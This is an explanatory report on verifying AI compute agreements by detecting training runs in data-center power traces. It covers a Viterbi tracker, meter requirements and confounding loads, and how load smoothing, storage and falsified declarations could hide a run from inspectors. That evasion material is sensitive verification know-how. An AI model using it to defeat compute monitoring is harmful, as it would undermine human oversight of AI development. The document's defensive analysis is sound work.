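The researchers' own detector is a Viterbi tracker, which finds the most likely path through a grid of noisy measurements. Engineers have used such trackers to follow the sound of vessels in sonar recordings, and physicists use them to search for continuous gravitational waves. The version for power traces has four steps.

1. Cut the trace into frames of 16 seconds, each starting 8 seconds after the last. Five minutes of data give 36 frames.
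2. Calculate a spectrum for each frame. The search range contains 23 frequency bins, each 0.0625 Hz wide.
3. Give each bin a contrast value, the natural logarithm of its power divided by the median power in that frame. An ordinary bin scores about 0, and a bin with 20 times the median power scores 3.
4. Find the path, with one bin per frame, that has the highest total contrast after subtracting 1 for every bin it moves up or down between frames.

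The grid below is an invented example with four frames and four of the 23 bins. The cadence rises during the first three frames and then holds steady. Bold type marks the best path.

| Frequency | 0 s | 8 s | 16 s | 24 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0000 Hz | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.9375 Hz | 0.1 | 0.4 | **2.9** | **3.1** |
| 0.8750 Hz | 0.3 | **2.8** | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.8125 Hz | **3.0** | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

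A detector that has to stay at one frequency does best at 0.9375 Hz, where the values add up to 6.5, or 1.6 per frame. The values on the bold path add up to 11.8. The path moves up one bin twice, for a total penalty of 2, which leaves 9.8, or 2.45 per frame.

Even this small grid has 256 possible paths, and the full one has about 10<sup>49</sup>. The software doesn't need to try them all, because it keeps only the best path to each cell. For example, a path that reaches the cell at 0.8750 Hz and 8 seconds from 0.8125 Hz brings 3.0 minus 1 for the move, or 2.0. A path that was already at 0.8750 Hz brings only 0.3. The second path can't end up with a higher total than the first, whatever comes later, so the software drops it and records 2.0 + 2.8 = 4.8 for the cell. Repeating this across the full grid takes fewer than 20,000 comparisons.

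The penalty for changing bins separates a drifting line from noise. Without it, the path could jump to the strongest bin in every frame, and random fluctuations would score well. With the penalty, jumping five bins to reach a contrast of 2 loses 3 points. A real line moves gradually and stays strong, so a path that follows it still scores well. In one of the researchers' examples, the best path through an inference trace scored 0.73 per frame, below the threshold of about 0.91.

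### How often it works

The next table gives the share of training runs each method detected in a single five-minute trace, at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Standard deviation of the drift | Viterbi tracker | Highest peak in an averaged spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% |
| 0.1 Hz | 100% | 59% |
| 0.4 Hz | 100% | 23% |
| 0.8 Hz | 99% | – |
| 1.5 Hz | 96% | – |

The study's main result, that the tracker detects at least 96% of undisguised training, comes from the last row. That row is a stress test, because a drift of 1.5 Hz is at least as large as any cadence in the model. Slowdowns of tens of percent would move a 1 Hz cadence by a few tenths of a hertz, and the tracker missed nothing at drifts of that size. Each figure comes from 200 simulated training traces, so the true rate behind the 96% could plausibly be from 92% to 98%.

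False alarms are a bigger practical problem than missed runs. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so at a 1% false-alarm rate a compliant facility would trigger about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combine the evidence from successive windows. For each new window, their software calculates $p$, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated compliant windows that scored at least as high. It then multiplies a running product, which starts at 1, by $1/(2\sqrt{p})$ and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000.

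A window that outscores all 5,000 multiplies the total by 35. Two such windows at the start are enough to trigger an alarm, so very clear training could be detected within ten minutes. An average window, with $p$ at 0.5, multiplies the total by 0.7. In 2,000 simulated days at a compliant facility, the software raised three false alarms. This calculation assumes that high scores in different windows are unrelated. Harmless equipment that cycles all day would violate that assumption and raise the total in window after window.

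### What the meter has to do

The tracker can use an ordinary meter. Detection stayed near 100% as the researchers reduced the sampling rate from 20 readings a second to 2, but fell to 33% at one.

A meter that takes two readings a second can't identify cadences above 1 Hz. Aliasing makes a 1.3 Hz swing, for example, appear at 0.7 Hz. The tracker still detects the swing because it only has to establish that a spectral line exists. But this depends on the meter having no anti-alias filter, which would remove frequencies too fast for the sampling rate. With a sharp filter, the meter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range.

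The faster, filtered meter is the better choice. Without a filter, oscillations from well outside the search range can also appear within that range. The 14.7 Hz oscillation that Dominion traced to UPS equipment would appear at 0.7 Hz on an unfiltered 2 Hz meter, and the tracker could wrongly classify it as training.

Averaging matters as much as the sampling rate. If a meter averages over one second, every reading of a 1 Hz swing covers a full cycle and includes the same mix of high and low power, so the swing disappears from the readings. With a half-second window, some readings fall mostly in the high phase and others mostly in the low phase, so 64% of the swing remains. The table shows the results of the earlier averaging formula for three cadences, along with the tracker's detection rate at 20 readings a second.

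| Averaging window | Swing left at 0.5 Hz | At 1 Hz | At 1.5 Hz | Runs detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | Nearly all |
| 0.5 seconds | 90% | 64% | 30% | 94% |
| 1 second | 64% | 0% | 21% | 32% |

The tracker still works with a half-second averaging window because it compares each frequency bin with others in the same frame. Averaging weakens both the line and the background fluctuations around it, so the contrast between them falls much less than the swing does. A one-second window removes the frequencies around 1 Hz, which are in the middle of the search range.

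This rules out some equipment that data centers and utilities already have, including Meta's rack sensors and ordinary SCADA systems. Phasor measurement units are fast enough. Full waveform recorders also capture faster oscillations, but Jenkins (2026) warns in *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers*, a post for the US Department of Energy, that they produce so much data that utilities struggle to send and store it. A verifier looking for a cadence near 1 Hz wouldn't have that problem, because 20 readings a second come to only 1.7 million numbers a day, or a few megabytes.

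The meter's position also matters. According to Baker and colleagues, a few standard electricity meters may be enough to measure a whole data center, while precise readings for each chip could require extra hardware in every server. A site meter also records cooling and other building loads, but these change too slowly to interfere much with a search for oscillations above 0.3 Hz. The verifier would have to make sure that all the site's power is metered, including power from any turbines on site.

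Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident packaging and borrow two ideas from nuclear inspections. Inspectors would read the meter's records on site under the owner's supervision, and the owner could examine a random sample of the devices to check that they do nothing besides metering. These two safeguards should make metering easier to accept, and so should the coarseness of the data. Measuring a whole building's power a few times a second reveals far less about a model than a fast sensor beside a chip, which has exposed a model's architecture in some experiments.

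### Other loads with a cadence

A detection shows that something large in the building is running on a regular cycle. Training is one explanation, but Kimpson and colleagues simulated five other loads that the meter could confuse with it:

- a GPU power controller that cycles at 0.4 Hz
- inference requests that arrive in regular bursts at 0.9 Hz
- a program unrelated to AI that alternates between heavy and light work
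- a job that calculates gradients but never updates the model
- a job that carries out complete training iterations and then discards each update

This test used three more elaborate classifiers instead of the single tracker score. They also use features such as harmonics and the shape of each cycle. All three separated ordinary training from ordinary inference perfectly, but they also labeled each of the other five loads as training in at least 97% of traces.

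No analysis of the power trace could distinguish real training from the job that discards its updates, because the two draw exactly the same power. An honest operator has little reason to run such a job, but the first three loads could occur in a compliant facility. So could large batches of offline inference, such as testing a model on thousands of questions, which repeat the same computation.

For example, the researchers measured a component between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz in the power draw of a single Nvidia A100, which came from the chip's own power controller. This component should matter less at a large site, because the controllers of different chips aren't synchronized and their fluctuations mostly cancel.

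The size of a swing in megawatts offers a further check that the tracker does not use, since it scores only contrast. At 667 W per GPU, a 10 MW swing requires about 15,000 H100s to change power together, and few jobs other than training would synchronize that many chips. A large swing would not prove that the facility is training a model, but it would make several of the other explanations less likely.

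A verifier could also keep a list of known lines for each facility, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their detectors, and treat any detected line that matches the list as weaker evidence. Compiling the list would require access to the building. It wouldn't help where an agreement allows fine-tuning or small training runs. These also have cadences, so the tracker would find their lines, but it couldn't show whether a job exceeded the permitted size. An alarm is therefore better used as a reason to demand logs or re-run some of the declared work than as proof of a violation.

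### Would it work on a real building?

Nobody has published a test of the tracker on a real facility's power. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure a multi-GPU training job with an external meter but don't yet have the equipment. Their model of inference is the least certain part of the simulation, because they haven't compared it with measured traces. If real inference is more regular than they assume, a threshold based on the model will cause more false alarms. They suggest that a verifier calibrate the detector on periods when the facility is known not to be training.

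Other simplifications could make the results too pessimistic. Real dips are probably deeper than those in the load model, which would produce a stronger line. If training caused the 0.4 Hz swing that Dominion traced to one data center, that also suggests a training cadence can still be detectable on the grid.

A more serious concern is that the tracker doesn't search below 0.3 Hz. The cadence estimated earlier for Llama 3 405B was 0.17 Hz, and the most common frequency at the Virginia site was 0.2 Hz. The tracker might still find their harmonics, at 0.34 and 0.4 Hz, but the researchers didn't test this. They note that a verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. A 60-second frame would contain about ten cycles of a 0.17 Hz swing, but five minutes of data would provide only nine overlapping frames, so the verifier would probably have to watch for longer.

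The assumption that the GPUs' power reaches the meter unchanged is reasonable for a 1 Hz swing with ordinary power supplies, but not where capacitors or batteries smooth the load. An operator may also be able to hide a training run, though the most effective methods in these simulations were expensive.

### Sensors closer to the chip

Sensors inside the data center can provide a different kind of evidence. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data.

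Their probe can't detect the cadence because it doesn't respond to frequencies below 34 Hz. The cadence is also weak on a single GPU, which has no other chips to wait for. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on one A100, the cadence changed the chip's power by only about 0.4%. The probe instead identifies training mainly by the drop in power during the update at the end of each iteration. The probe and the site meter therefore detect different signs of training, and a verifier could use one to check the other.

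Data from a GPU's built-in sensors can also identify training. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine sensor readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine GPU models, and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. Combining the signals makes up for the slow sampling. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* reports a similar result from power readings on one GPU. A detector fitted only to Llama training runs also recognized the training of Qwen, another family of language models, and distinguished it from inference and from training an image classifier.

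These methods require more access or more trust than a site meter does. The built-in readings pass through hardware and software that the operator controls, so they are useful to an outside verifier only if the operator can't alter them. An external probe avoids that problem, but someone has to install it inside the server and protect it. Baker and colleagues estimate that one sensor for every data center AI chip would require millions of devices. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one GPU, so it is unclear how well their classifier would work on other hardware.

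## What does smoothing do to power traces as evidence?

The tracker's detection rates assume that the swing reaches the meter at full strength. Operators have ordinary reasons to reduce the swing, since utilities limit such swings and they wear out equipment. How much evidence remains depends on how the operator smooths the load and where the verifier measures it.

### Where the swing disappears

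Dummy work and power floors change the GPU's power draw, so every meter from the chip to the utility records a smoother load. Capacitors and batteries don't change the GPU's draw, so meters on the GPU side of them still record the full swing, while meters on the grid side record a smaller one.

| Smoothing | Trace at the GPU | Trace at the rack's input | Trace at the grid connection point |
|---|---|---|---|
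| None | Full swing | Full swing | Full swing |
| Dummy work | Very short dips | Very short dips, spread out by the power supply | As at the rack |
| Power floor | Shallow dips | Shallow dips | Shallow dips |
| Storage in the rack | Full swing | Nearly flat, until the storage fills or runs out | As at the rack |
| Site batteries | Full swing | Full swing | Reduced swing |

The short dips that remain when GPUs run dummy work look shallower when measured outside the rack. A power supply that takes 50 milliseconds to change its input current turns a deep 5-millisecond dip into a shallower, longer one. But the missing energy is the same, so if the dips recur once per second, the 1 Hz peak in the power spectrum stays nearly as high.

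NVIDIA's GB300 power supply test, which measured both sides of the capacitors, supports the rack storage row. An operator may also combine methods. Parshall calculates that a power floor and the GB300's 65 joules of storage per GPU could together cover the dips that remain because dummy work takes 25–100 milliseconds to react. Those dips would then appear only on the GPU side of the capacitors.

### Meeting a limit leaves a visible line

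Utilities allow some variation in load. You and colleagues cite limits on the load's range and on individual frequencies, along with a recommended measure of how much a site weakens its oscillations. A site can meet all of these and still have a clear line in its power spectrum.

Suppose the power of a 100 MW site rises and falls by 50 MW once a second, roughly as a sine wave. Storage on the site acts as a simple low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones. If its corner frequency is $f_c$, the share of a swing at frequency $f$ that gets through is

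$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(f/f_c)^2}}$$

A smoothing filter with a corner frequency of 0.1 Hz leaves about 10% of a 1 Hz swing. The grid then supplies a peak-to-peak swing of 5 MW, or an amplitude of 2.5 MW, which is well within Southern Company's 10 MW cap.

A good meter would still show that swing clearly. Kimpson and colleagues assume a random error of 0.5% per reading, which is 0.5 MW here. Combining the 320 readings in each of the tracker's 16-second frames reduces the error to about 0.04 MW at any one frequency. The spectral line that remains after smoothing is about 60 times as high as that error.

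The next table applies the same comparison to other methods, using the shares calculated in earlier sections. The battery row uses a finding, cited in *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing*, that grid-forming batteries offset only 40–60% of load fluctuations, depending on the grid. The dummy-work rows assume half-second dips.

| Smoothing | Share of the line left | Amplitude | Multiple of the meter's error |
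|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25 MW | 630 |
| Grid-forming site battery | 40–60% | 10–15 MW | 250–380 |
| Floor at 90% of TDP, dips to 50% | 20% | 5 MW | 130 |
| Simple filter with a 0.1 Hz corner | 10% | 2.5 MW | 60 |
| Dummy work, 25 ms reaction | 8% | 2 MW | 50 |
| Dummy work, 5 ms reaction | 1.6% | 0.4 MW | 10 |
| *EasyRider*'s rack battery | 1.6% | 0.4 MW | 10 |

In this example, cutting the line by 60% meets the 10 MW cap, but reducing it to the meter's error takes a cut of more than 99.8%. The gap is narrower at bigger sites, because the cap stays the same and the meter's error grows with the load. But even at 1.5 GW, a line at the cap would be about 17 times the error.

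In practice, changes in the power drawn by other equipment in the building will usually hide a weak line before the meter's error does. Parshall compared pairs of meters on the same power flow at two research campuses. When readings were averaged over 8 seconds or more, ordinary changes in the load were 11 to 45 times as large as the disagreement between the meters. Those results don't apply directly to a 1 Hz line in a data center, but they suggest that the last two rows of the table are much less reliable than the others.

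Simulations also suggest that partial smoothing preserves the evidence. Kimpson and colleagues raised the power in each dip toward the computing level, much as dummy work and power floors do, and the tracker detected every run at every setting they tried. A completely filled dip would leave nothing to detect. The tracker also detected every run when they stretched each change in power over as much as a second.

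They also simulated a power supply path that suppresses a band of frequencies about 0.7 Hz wide. Halving the swing at the center of the band lowered detection by at most two percentage points. Removing 90–100% of the swing at 1.0–1.2 Hz cut detection to 45–63%. The simulated path resembles the storage system in *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing*, whose controller uses a band-pass filter to pick out the grid's vulnerable frequency. Such a system could leave the power trace of a job with a different cadence almost unchanged.

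Storage can also cause false alarms. The 0.1 Hz filter weakens fast fluctuations more than slow ones, so if a serving load fluctuated equally at all frequencies, its filtered trace would have about nine times as much power near 0.3 Hz as near 1 Hz. The tracker compares each frequency with the middle of its range, so ordinary noise at the low end would score about 2 per frame, far above the threshold of 0.91. A verifier would have to correct for the filter or set a new threshold using records from the same site when it wasn't training. Kimpson and colleagues measured how much a low-pass filter weakens the line, but didn't test detection on filtered traces.

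Cost may determine how far operators smooth power beyond the utility's limit. Extra smoothing from dummy work or a power floor uses more electricity, which is a reason to stop once the site complies. With storage, operators may smooth as much as the equipment allows, because NVIDIA points out that a lower peak lets them fit more racks into the same power supply. Storage is therefore more likely than dummy work or a power floor to unintentionally remove a line from the power trace measured on the grid side.

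### What Meta's trace can support

Smoothing may still have left a visible line in the power trace of Meta's 150 MW data center, even though Meta reported that dummy work "completely mitigated" the pulses. At the same 0.5% error per reading, a 16-second frame at the grid connection point would have an error of about 0.06 MW, or 0.7 W for each of the 83,000 GPUs. If every GPU's power still rose and fell by 2 W around its average, in step with the others, the line would be about three times that error.

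An ordinary plot of a cluster's power wouldn't show a ripple that small. Ardestani and colleagues had an oscilloscope fast enough to look for one, which they connected to a rack's input to check the power supplies' readings. They don't report using it to test the smoothing, so it is unknown whether the dummy work also hid the job from a verifier's meter.

### What a missing line is worth

A verifier can quantify this with odds, the probability that a site is training divided by the probability that it isn't. After each observation, the verifier multiplies the odds by the ratio of how often training sites produce that observation to how often other sites do.

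The tracker detects at least 96% of unsmoothed training runs, with false alarms in 1% of windows. A detection therefore multiplies the odds that the load is training rather than serving by at least 96 (0.96 / 0.01). A window with no detection cuts those odds by a factor of about 25 or more (0.99 / 0.04).

If half of all training sites smooth their load so well that no line remains, the chance of seeing no line at a training site is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 52%. A missing line then only halves the odds that a site is training. A visible line still raises those odds 48-fold, because serving sites are no more likely to produce one than before. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of smoothed training sites and shows how a verifier who initially gives a site a 20% chance of training would update that estimate.

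| Training sites with no visible line | No line cuts the odds | A line raises the odds | 20% becomes, without a line | 20% becomes, with a line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25-fold | 96-fold | 1% | 96% |
| 10% | 7-fold | 86-fold | 3% | 96% |
| 50% | 1.9-fold | 48-fold | 12% | 92% |
| 90% | 1.1-fold | 10-fold | 19% | 71% |

Smoothing weakens a missing spectral line as evidence against training much faster than it weakens a detected line as evidence of training. If only one training site in ten has no visible line, a missing line already loses most of its value as evidence, while a detected line keeps nearly all of its value.

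Watching for longer doesn't fix this. If a job is unsmoothed, each additional window without a line makes training less likely. But a job whose line is below the background can go undetected for a month as well as for five minutes. If half of training sites are like that, even an endless record without a line can at most halve the odds of training.

The 48-fold figure is fragile because it depends on the 1% false-alarm rate. Parshall ran a different detector on real recordings from a university campus and set its threshold for about one false alarm a day. The median test came close to that rate, but three of eighteen tests on individual phases gave 7 to 13 times as many false alarms because the background changed from week to week. With false alarms in 10% of windows, a line would raise the odds only about fivefold.

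Periodic work other than training has a similar effect. If 5% of serving sites ran such work, for example large batches of offline inference, the factor would fall from 48 to about 8.

### What smoothing leaves behind

Parshall lists several features that could remain in the power trace of a smoothed job. The list comes from the AI-written appendices, and nobody has measured any of these features at a real installation that uses smoothing, so they are best treated as hypotheses to test.

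| Feature | Smoothing that leaves it | Does it separate training from serving? |
|---|---|---|
| A brief drop in every iteration | Dummy work | Yes, if the meter can pick it out |
| A smaller swing at the cadence | Power floors, undersized storage | Yes, as a weaker form of the original line |
| Ramps when a job starts or stops | All methods | Partly |
| Crashes and restarts | All methods, unless the pause is short | Partly |
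| Extra energy use | Dummy work, power floors and, to a small extent, storage | No |
| A steady load around the clock | All methods | Only weakly |

The first two features are the most useful because they repeat at the cadence. Parshall's brief drops are hard to find one at a time. On a power line carrying about 0.7 MW to part of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the total load dropped by 15 kW or more for less than half a second hundreds or thousands of times a day. By comparison, dummy work on 16 GPUs would leave drops of only about 2.4 kW. A verifier would have to add up many iterations, as a spectrum does.

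One of Parshall's tests added the Llama 2 fine-tuning job on 16 H100s to the Berkeley recording. The detector needed a swing of only 0.50–0.59 kW, less than 0.1% of the load on the line, to find the job in 80% of hours. The job's actual swing was about 2.4 kW.

H100s don't offer power floors, but a floor at 90% of their TDP would have held these 16 GPUs at 10.1 kW during the dips. They drew about 11 kW while computing, so the remaining swing would have been about 0.9 kW, still more than the detector needed. However, the simulated job was wired to one of the line's three phases, and the detector compared that phase with the other two to cancel most of the background. When Parshall spread the same job evenly over all three, its pulse mostly disappeared. A large data center balances its phases, so a verifier couldn't use this comparison there.

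Starts, stops and crashes are harder to interpret. When a GPU fails in a serving fleet, one copy of a model goes offline and the others continue, whereas a synchronous job stops entirely. A site that repeatedly lost most of its load and recovered minutes later would look more like a training site, even if smoothing turned each fall into a gentle ramp. But maintenance and electrical faults can also take down a whole serving site at once, and a power floor would hide most of the fall if its stop delay were longer than the interruption. Small jobs would rarely crash, since Llama 3's failure rate, scaled to 16 GPUs, gives about one crash every 132 days.

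A verifier can learn very little from extra energy use. A meter records the total, and the verifier doesn't know what the site would have used without dummy work. An increase of 4–8% could equally come from hot weather or a few more racks.

### Finding a computing load from the grid

A steady load is weak evidence of training, but Parshall uses it to find undeclared computing sites. The concern is a training run spread over many small sites. Each site would train its own copy of the model and exchange updates only occasionally, a method known as DiLoCo. Parshall assumes that inspectors check declared data centers by other means.

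The smallest site in the analysis has 16 H100s and draws about 26 kW including cooling, as much as about 20 American households. Its load factor, which is average load divided by peak load, would be close to 1. Most businesses close at night and have a load factor of around 0.5. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. Smoothing power within each training iteration makes little difference to identifying a site by its load factor, because utility meters that record 15-minute averages don't show such short swings.

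Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that each site drew 20–40 kW. BC Hydro compared the power entering parts of its network with the total on customers' meters and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

The method is weaker when the GPUs share a meter with a much larger customer. Parshall estimates that a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need about 130 of the 16-GPU sites, and that 235,000 American sites use enough power to mask a site of that size. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 130 within two years. This assumes that inspectors never miss the GPUs at a site they visit, and that utilities notice every case where the GPUs add 20% or more to a customer's load. A simple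 screen of monthly energy use missed 17–26% of such cases, which would roughly double the number of inspections needed.

None of this shows what the GPUs are doing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for larger sites. It estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 MW continuously, which a utility would notice, but the size of the load doesn't identify the site as an AI facility. A 1 MW load, for example, could be a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse.

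At a site already known to hold AI chips, a flat load is weak evidence of training, because demand for serving usually rises and falls over the day and week. But an operator could also flatten a serving site's load by running batch work in quiet hours, or by using dummy work or energy storage.

### Is smoothing equipment a sign of training?

A verifier could more plausibly treat load smoothing as a sign of training when it required special equipment that only a training site seemed to need. NVIDIA now builds capacitors into its standard racks, and its June 2026 datasheet lists "Intelligent Power Smoothing" among the features of a Vera Rubin rack that it sells for both training and inference. If every buyer gets the capacitors, their presence doesn't make it more likely that a site is training.

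Companies also disagree about whether inference needs smoothing. NVIDIA writes that training and inference both create large load swings, while Uptime Institute holds that inference does not. NVIDIA has an interest in selling the feature to everyone, and its post gives no measurements of inference swings. Even if Uptime Institute is right, an inference operator could get smoothing equipment just by buying current hardware. Site batteries are ambiguous evidence of training too, because they also provide backup power and reduce peak demand.

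How an operator uses the equipment is more informative. A serving site has little reason to use 10% more GPU energy month after month, so constant dummy work or a permanently high power floor would be moderate evidence of training. The GB200's lifetime counter, which Choukse and colleagues describe, might also help, because a rapid fall in the counter would suggest frequent, deep dips in power. But a verifier would have nothing to compare the counter with until readings from known training and serving sites are published.

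### Measuring before the storage

Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that storage large enough to flatten the load would erase the line at an outside meter, and that operators may install it to help the grid. They propose putting a meter between the storage and the GPUs, or on the storage itself. A meter on the storage works because the storage has to supply the changes in power that the grid doesn't. For example, if a site battery flattens a 50 MW swing with equal time at high and low power, the battery alternates between charging at 25 MW and discharging at 25 MW, at the cadence of the job.

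This is easy enough for a battery beside the building, where one meter on the battery's cable could be enough. If the storage is inside the racks, the meters have to be there too. In a GB300 rack, the full power swing appears only on the direct-current side of the power supplies. At 36 GPUs per rack, a cluster the size of Meta's would have about 2,300 racks to meter.

The verifier wouldn't need to measure every rack, because the power draw of all racks in a synchronous job swings in step. If a job used half the racks, seven chosen at random would include at least one of the job's racks more than 99% of the time. If it used a tenth, the verifier would need to measure 44 to exceed 99%. Measuring several racks at once would also show whether their swings have the same timing, which would help rule out a cycle in one device's controller as the cause. The drawbacks are more intrusive access and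 more meters to protect from tampering.

Moving the meter does not remove the smoothing caused by dummy work or power floors. Gargiulo and Kulp built a very fast probe for the GPU's cables to look for other features of training, but dummy work was not one of the four countermeasures they tested.

### Disclosing the settings

The verifier could ask the operator for its power-floor settings, which the operator could export from the management tools that NVIDIA supports. The operator could also declare any dummy work it runs and the size of its energy storage.

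If operators disclosed their smoothing, a missing line in a power trace would again be evidence that a site isn't running a large synchronous job. Suppose an operator of 83,000 GB200s declares a power floor at 90% of TDP and no other smoothing. A synchronous job that used the full TDP while computing and fell to the floor between computations would still swing by 120 W per GPU, or 10 MW in total. If a meter showed no swing near that size, the site would probably not be running such a job, unless the declaration was false.

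That exception is the weakness of the approach, because the operator controls the software that the settings pass through. Some equipment also has no such settings to export. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford rack prototype, much like *EasyRider*'s, that needs no changes to system software. An inspector would have to examine the circuit or measure the power on both sides of it.

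A verifier could test a declaration by asking the operator to switch off the smoothing for a few minutes. Switching it off across a whole site might break the utility's limits, but the operator could do it one section at a time. Each of Meta's five buildings has about 30 MW and four data halls, so one hall draws about 7.5 MW. Even if that whole load swung, the swing would stay under a 10 MW cap. The verifier would have to pick the time and give no warning, because an operator with notice could pause a job. The test works for dummy work, power floors and storage with a bypass, but capacitors built into a power supply may have no off switch.

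### Adding other evidence

Koopmanschap and Barten recommend power data as a complement to satellite and aerial images, since a site that looks like an ordinary building may still draw an unusual amount of power. At a declared site, the question is what the chips are doing, so re-running logged work on trusted hardware is a more relevant complement to power data than images are.

Suppose such a check would miss one training site in ten and almost never flag an honest one. In the earlier example where half of training sites show no line, a missing line reduced a 20% suspicion to 12%. Passing the second check would reduce it further to about 1%, which is what a missing line alone would achieve if no site smoothed its load. The 1% figure holds only if the two methods fail independently. An operator who falsified both the logs and the smoothing settings would defeat both methods, so at least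 one check has to rely on equipment that the operator doesn't control.
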